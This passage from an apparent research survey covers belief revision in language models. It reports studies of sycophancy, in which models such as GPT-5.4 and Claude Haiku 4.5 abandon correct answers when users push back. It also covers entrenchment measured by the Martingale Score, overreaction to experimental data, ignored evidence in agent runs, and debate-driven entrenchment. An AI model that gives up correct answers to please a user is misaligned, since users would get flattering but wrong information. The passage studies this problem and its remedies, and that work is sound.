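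Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, also varied a source's stated accuracy, but tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. They added a claim supporting a wrong option to exam questions that the models had answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, so they responded to the strength of the evidence. The study did not measure confidence before and after the claim, so it can't show whether the response was too strong.

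Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured the prior but not the size of the change. They sampled each model's answer 50 or 100 times, then had a user suggest a different, wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when all its samples had agreed and 21.9% when they had not. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 16.6% and 18.1%. Guo and colleagues call any switch after complete agreement "pure sycophancy", meaning deference to the user despite certainty. But an unlikely answer may not appear in 50 samples, so some of these models may have been slightly unsure.

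How often a model changes its answer also depends on the kind of challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models, comparing each challenge with the same conversation without it. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers rose by 38.1 percentage points when the user asserted the opposite view, but by 4.7 when the user only expressed doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten of the models, rankings based on the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated, so a single rate is not enough to determine which model is most easily swayed.

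Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell corrections from mistakes. When a user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, and it often recalculated before replying. Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, and most of its changes came without any visible calculation. Counting changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's mistakes.

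### Confidence before and after a complaint

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured confidence before and after a challenge in five Gemini models, up to Gemini 4.0 Argon. Each model judged whether code met each requirement in a list, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Its confidence fell by about the same amount for requirements that the code met and those it did not. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement had been met. This rate ranged from 8.5% to 17.1% across the five models and was 9.9% for Argon.

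An equal fall can be rational, because a vague complaint doesn't identify which requirements are broken. If users complain twice as often about broken requirements as about working ones, a complaint should halve the odds for both kinds of requirement, taking a confidence of 0.90 to 0.82. Bui's complaints had no stated reliability, so there is no Bayesian value to compare the fall with. The results show that newer models still lose confidence under criticism, but not whether they overreact as much as Gemma 3 did.

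The measured change also depends on which confidence signal researchers use, and one signal could show a large loss of confidence where another shows none. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several signals in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Stated confidence fell as the user kept replying, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved, but the length-normalized probability of the answer often rose. P(True) barely moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 on average when such an argument made the model abandon a right one.

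### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Making a model less responsive to pressure can also make it less responsive to good advice. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from a user and from a source described as trustworthy. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98%. Opus 5 may be rigid, but Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how certain the models were of their answers could explain the contrast. When they added instructions against sycophancy, the same model followed both users and trustworthy sources less often. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off with several training and prompting methods.

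Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down its main claims, evidence and confidence before it reads any feedback. The agent then follows a rule to keep well-supported work when a complaint is vague and to check it when the complaint is specific. In tests of the five models, each with 15 good drafts and five flawed ones, mistaken criticism led ordinary agents to spoil 41 of the 75 good drafts. Agents that wrote the record after reading the criticism spoiled 34, and those that wrote it before spoiled 9. The agents that wrote it before still fixed 23 of the 25 flawed drafts after valid criticism, compared with 24 without the method.

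The advantage over telling a model to stand firm was smaller on hard exam questions. Bui averaged the share of mistaken hints a model resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted. Across four Gemini models, this average was 67% without help, 72% with the strongest instruction to stand firm and 74% with Bui's method. On another set of questions, the method reduced how often Gemini 3.5 Flash abandoned right answers from 9.4% to 5.4%. But the average of the shares of right answers kept and wrong answers corrected fell from 77.4% to 70.2%, which implies that the share corrected fell from about 64% to 46%.

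## Measuring belief revision against evidence

An adviser's stated accuracy determines how far a model's confidence should move. Most evidence, such as a news report or a failed experiment, comes without such a number, so nobody can say exactly how much it should change a forecast. Researchers can still test whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its next revision. For a rational reasoner it does not, which is called the martingale property.

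### The Martingale Score

The property follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and is about to read a poll that points to the right outcome 70% of the time. The poll will favour the event with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the model's belief should then rise to 0.78. Otherwise it should fall to 0.39. Weighted by their chances, these two values average 0.60, which is where the model started. The same is true of any event $A$ and any set of possible findings $e$:

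$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(A \mid e) = P(A)$$

He and colleagues measure departures from this property with a regression. For question $i$, let $b_i$ be the belief before a step of reasoning (the prior) and $\Delta b_i$ the change during it. They fit the line $\Delta b_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_i + \epsilon_i$ and call its slope the Martingale Score:

$$M = \hat\beta_1 = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \bar b)}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}$$

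Suppose one belief goes from 0.8 to 0.86 and another from 0.3 to 0.28. The updates are +0.06 and −0.02, and the priors are 0.5 apart. With only two points, the line passes through both, so its slope $M$ is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Both beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned, which is entrenchment. A rational reasoner's expected score is zero. A negative score suggests overreaction, because beliefs that have moved too far tend to move back at the next step.

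The score leaves out the intercept $\beta_0$, so it can miss some predictable updates and mislabel others. If every belief rises by 0.1, the direction is perfectly predictable but the slope is zero. If both final beliefs in the example were 0.1 higher, the slope would still be 0.16, even though the belief that started at 0.3 would have moved toward 0.5, to 0.38.

### Entrenchment in six models

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models forecast events from prediction sites, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers ran each combination with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking,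 and with one that told the model to argue only for its existing belief.

Of the 54 chain-of-thought combinations, 51 had positive scores, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The table shows averages of the published results for the six models and three prompts.

| Questions | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Contested opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
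| Paper decisions | 0.057 | 0.143 |

The published average for paper decisions with a chain of thought is higher, at 0.086, but it matches the average of the scores' absolute values. In a regression over all the data, debate is associated with less entrenchment, although the average score for paper decisions was higher with debate.

These scores apply to a single step of reasoning, so even a small score can compound over many steps. At 0.037 per step, two forecasts that begin 0.20 apart would be about 0.29 apart after ten steps. The critical-thinking prompt made almost no difference, with an average score of 0.072 against 0.075 with no prompt. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, was clearly the least entrenched. He et al. did not study such models systematically, so the result may not apply to current ones.

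Higher Martingale Scores were associated with worse forecasts. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. Answering "50%" every time gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the model, prompt, reasoning method and type of question. Because the analysis compares whole experimental conditions, it can't show that entrenchment made any particular forecast worse. The researchers also acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not demonstrate the link for decisions on papers.

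### What else could produce a positive slope

He et al. considered both token probabilities and stated confidence too poorly calibrated to measure these beliefs, so they had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and assign a probability at every step. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each checked about 20 problems, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models.

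The slope could be biased even though the correlations are good. The prompt asked the judge for its own belief as an independent observer, so the score may partly measure how persuasive GPT-4o found the text. This could explain why the three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from paper decisions with the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. If the tested model and the judge started with different opinions, a one-sided argument would have pulled the judge away from its own starting point, and the slope would have been negative.

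The judge also saw all the steps at once. The prompt told it to rate each step using only the text up to that point, but seeing the conclusion could have influenced its ratings of earlier steps. Suppose two beliefs start at 0.3 and two at 0.7, and in each pair one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1. The true slope is zero. If hindsight moves each recorded prior a fifth of the way towards the final belief, the slope becomes 0.04, which is about the average score for forecasts. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove this problem.

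Overcautious first answers can also produce a positive slope. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to events that happen 65% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 35% of the time. If reasoning moves these beliefs to 0.65 and 0.35, the slope is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, even though the update corrected the priors and improved the forecasts. The Brier scores are evidence against this explanation for the forecasts, since such corrections would make higher Martingale Scores go with better accuracy. The explanation remains possible for contested opinions, which have no outcomes to check against.

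Noise in the recorded beliefs has the opposite effect. If the judge happens to rate a prior too high, the update from it looks too low, which creates a negative relation between the two. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* derives the size of the effect. For a rational reasoner whose true beliefs have variance $V$, independent rating errors with variance $\sigma^2$ give an expected slope of about

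$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}$$

If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.05, this is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 found the bias during a search for bugs, but its proposed correction was incomplete.

The researchers' own correction takes the covariance of the next update with the previous belief and divides it by the covariance of the current belief with the previous one. The next update doesn't include the previous belief's rating error, so that error no longer creates a false relation. On a simulated rational agent with noisy ratings, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was +0.002. The correction assumes that rating errors at different steps are unrelated, which is doubtful when a judge rates a whole chain in one reply.

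Noise alone therefore can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and correcting for it would probably raise them. But hindsight and overcautious priors could mean the true figure is lower, so the size of the entrenchment is uncertain.

### Overreaction to experimental data

The biochemical study applied the corrected score to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they searched for the best chemical or protein design. In one task, a model chose among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed five experiments and received the results from a database. A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the model's reasoning in each round and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination. The researchers also inferred the model's beliefs from the experiments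 it chose, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76.

All five models overreacted to new data on all six datasets in the belief analysis. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as in later rounds. The models still overreacted when the prompt replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when it recast the task as a search over items such as cars and birds.

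A test devised by the economists Augenblick and Rabin gave the same result. It compares the squared movement of beliefs with the fall in uncertainty, which are equal on average for a rational reasoner. A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has moved a lot but ends as uncertain as it began. Beliefs that routinely do this are moving too much, and the models' beliefs moved too much even after a correction for noise.

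The paper concludes that the tasks rule out entrenchment. This is justified for the models' general tendency, but an average can hide a fixed opinion about one option. In a test covering 750 selections, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand in one dataset. The models also mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, yet kept proposing combinations close to those already in the prompt. When the researchers removed past results from the prompt and left the model with a statistical tool trained on those results, it explored more. A model can therefore revise its beliefs too much and still be rigid in what it tries next.

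The main difference from He and colleagues' study is that the biochemical models received new data, not just their own arguments. The studies also differed in their models and the form of the beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model that reads only its own sampled answers. Those answers contain no outside evidence, so a systematic shift in the model's beliefs is a sign of instability.

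A model that gives too much weight to whatever text it has just read could produce both results. Its own one-sided argument would entrench its belief, and a new measurement would move that belief too far. Kawada and Kellis's finding that models gave their earlier beliefs too little weight fits this explanation. Testing it would require running the same models on the same questions, with and without new data.

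### Evidence that scientific agents leave unused

Agents also have to connect each result to a hypothesis, and a probability on a single question doesn't measure whether they do. Ríos-García and colleagues studied this by turning each run into a graph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps and drew arrows between them, such as from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicts. The researchers then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. They counted evidence as ignored when no arrow led from it to a later judgement or hypothesis.

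In one run, an agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It retrieved 20 possible structures, including the correct one, then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list.

The 68% rate of ignored evidence comes from a balanced sample of the study's more than 25,000 runs. In the same sample, agents never revised a hypothesis in 71% of runs and revised one after contrary evidence in 26%. The models differed considerably:

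| Pattern found in a run | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Belief revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |

GPT-OSS-120B ignored evidence in the fewest runs but also revised its beliefs in the fewest, so ignored evidence is a poor measure of rigidity by itself. A run counts as ignoring evidence if the agent leaves even one result unused, so an agent that makes 20 observations and has a 5% chance of leaving each one unused would be counted in 64% of its runs. The 26% figure for belief revision is also limited, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to abandon it. A better measure would be the share of contradictions that led to a revision.

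The labelling may exaggerate the problem. Experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they reviewed, but they mostly checked items that the labelling model had already marked. Evidence counts as ignored when arrows are missing, and the model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. It also processed each record in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily have missed that the agent used a result much later. The paper also reports inconsistent rates of revision after contrary evidence. The introduction to its appendix gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed results give 41% and 21%.

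In the same study, the researchers tested more directly whether agents can escape a mistaken line of reasoning by having them continue from the steps of earlier failed runs. When agents inherited a nearly complete failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time at identifying molecules from spectra or identifying ions in a solution, but at least 40% of the time at a task that involved building a machine-learning model. The paper attributes the low figures to anchoring on faulty reasoning. For the ions, they may also be partly due to the limited volume of each sample, some of which was used up by the replayed tests.

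### Why average log probabilities cannot identify rigidity

Ríos-García and colleagues also compared these experiments with token confidence, which they could measure only for GPT-OSS-120B. They averaged the log probability of the most likely token at each position over every message and every run in a domain. The mean was about −0.20 (a typical token probability of 0.82) in domains with a set procedure, such as running a simulation, and −0.27 (0.76) in those that required testing hypotheses or planning a chemical synthesis.

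The researchers used the averages to help interpret how agents performed after inheriting steps from successful runs. In the domains with higher token confidence, one or two good steps improved results. In the others, agents improved only when they inherited almost the whole solution. The comparison supports a link between low token confidence and difficult tasks, but it covers only a few domains, which also differ in vocabulary. A chemical formula may be harder to predict than a routine command for reasons unrelated to belief.

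Neither average can show whether an agent was rigid in a particular run. An average over the whole run combines the tokens from before and after the evidence arrived, so it hides any difference between them, and it gives every token equal weight. Suppose a run has 2,000 tokens and contrary evidence makes the agent doubt its hypothesis, so that the log probability of the one token naming it falls from −0.05 to −2.30. The average for the run falls by only about 0.001, so it would be practically the same if the agent had ignored the evidence.

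### Belief before and after an observation

To measure rigidity in a single run, researchers need to ask about one fact at known points. *Seeing Isn't Believing* does this for agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The researchers add a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether a key is in a box, and subtract the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes". They then subtract the difference they get when they ask the question without the history, which removes a general preference for either word. For example, if the difference is 1.5 with the history and 2.0 without it, the result is −0.5. The history has moved the agent towards "no", even though "yes" is still the more likely reply.

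Researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent had neglected a new observation in its reasoning, and measured the agent's belief three times. Before the action that led to the observation, the agent had no strong belief. After the action, but before seeing its result, the agent had a strong but wrong belief. After the observation, the belief moved slightly in the right direction but on average stayed wrong. The researchers call this belief inertia. Because they selected cases of neglect, the experiment can't show how common belief inertia is.

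When the researchers added a description of the true situation to the history, the agents corrected their beliefs and completed more tasks. In the researchers' remedy, the agent writes down what it expects from an action, compares that with what it observes, and updates a written summary of its beliefs. With DeepSeek V3.2, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose only slightly, from 47.6% to 49.8%, for an agent that already reasoned before acting. With a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, success on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory rose from 13.7% to 45.3%.

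### Debate and familiar problems

Agents in a group can come to hold a belief more firmly than any of them would alone. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Fibonacci Nim, a game whose best move is mathematically known. It measured belief in a move as the share of 20 samples that chose it. Any move chosen in more than half the samples at the start became more common after three rounds of debate, whether it was right or wrong.

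They describe the change with a simple model in which two agents either agree or settle their disagreement according to how popular a move was at the start:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t^2 + 2p_t(1-p_t)\,p_0$$

A move that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.78, 0.85 and 0.90 over three rounds, while one that starts at 0.3 falls to 0.10. The formula fitted the results closely, even though it doesn't include the quality of the arguments. In He and colleagues' forecasting tests, by contrast, debate removed the positive slope. They made the two copies defend opposing sides, which may have prevented early agreement. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced.

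Models may also reinterpret a problem to fit a familiar solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 164 mathematics problems and puzzles altered so that the usual solution no longer works. In a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model read "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

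The main score counts only attempts in which a judge found early signs that the model had understood the new condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3% with its reasoning mode off and 38.3% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 80.0% to 65.9%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed (70.1% and 69.4%), so long reasoning does not always lower scores. Suspecting a typing error is sometimes reasonable, so Jang and colleagues added reminders that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow the instructions as written. On altered competition problems, these reminders raised Qwen3-32B's score from 33% to between 38% and 45%.
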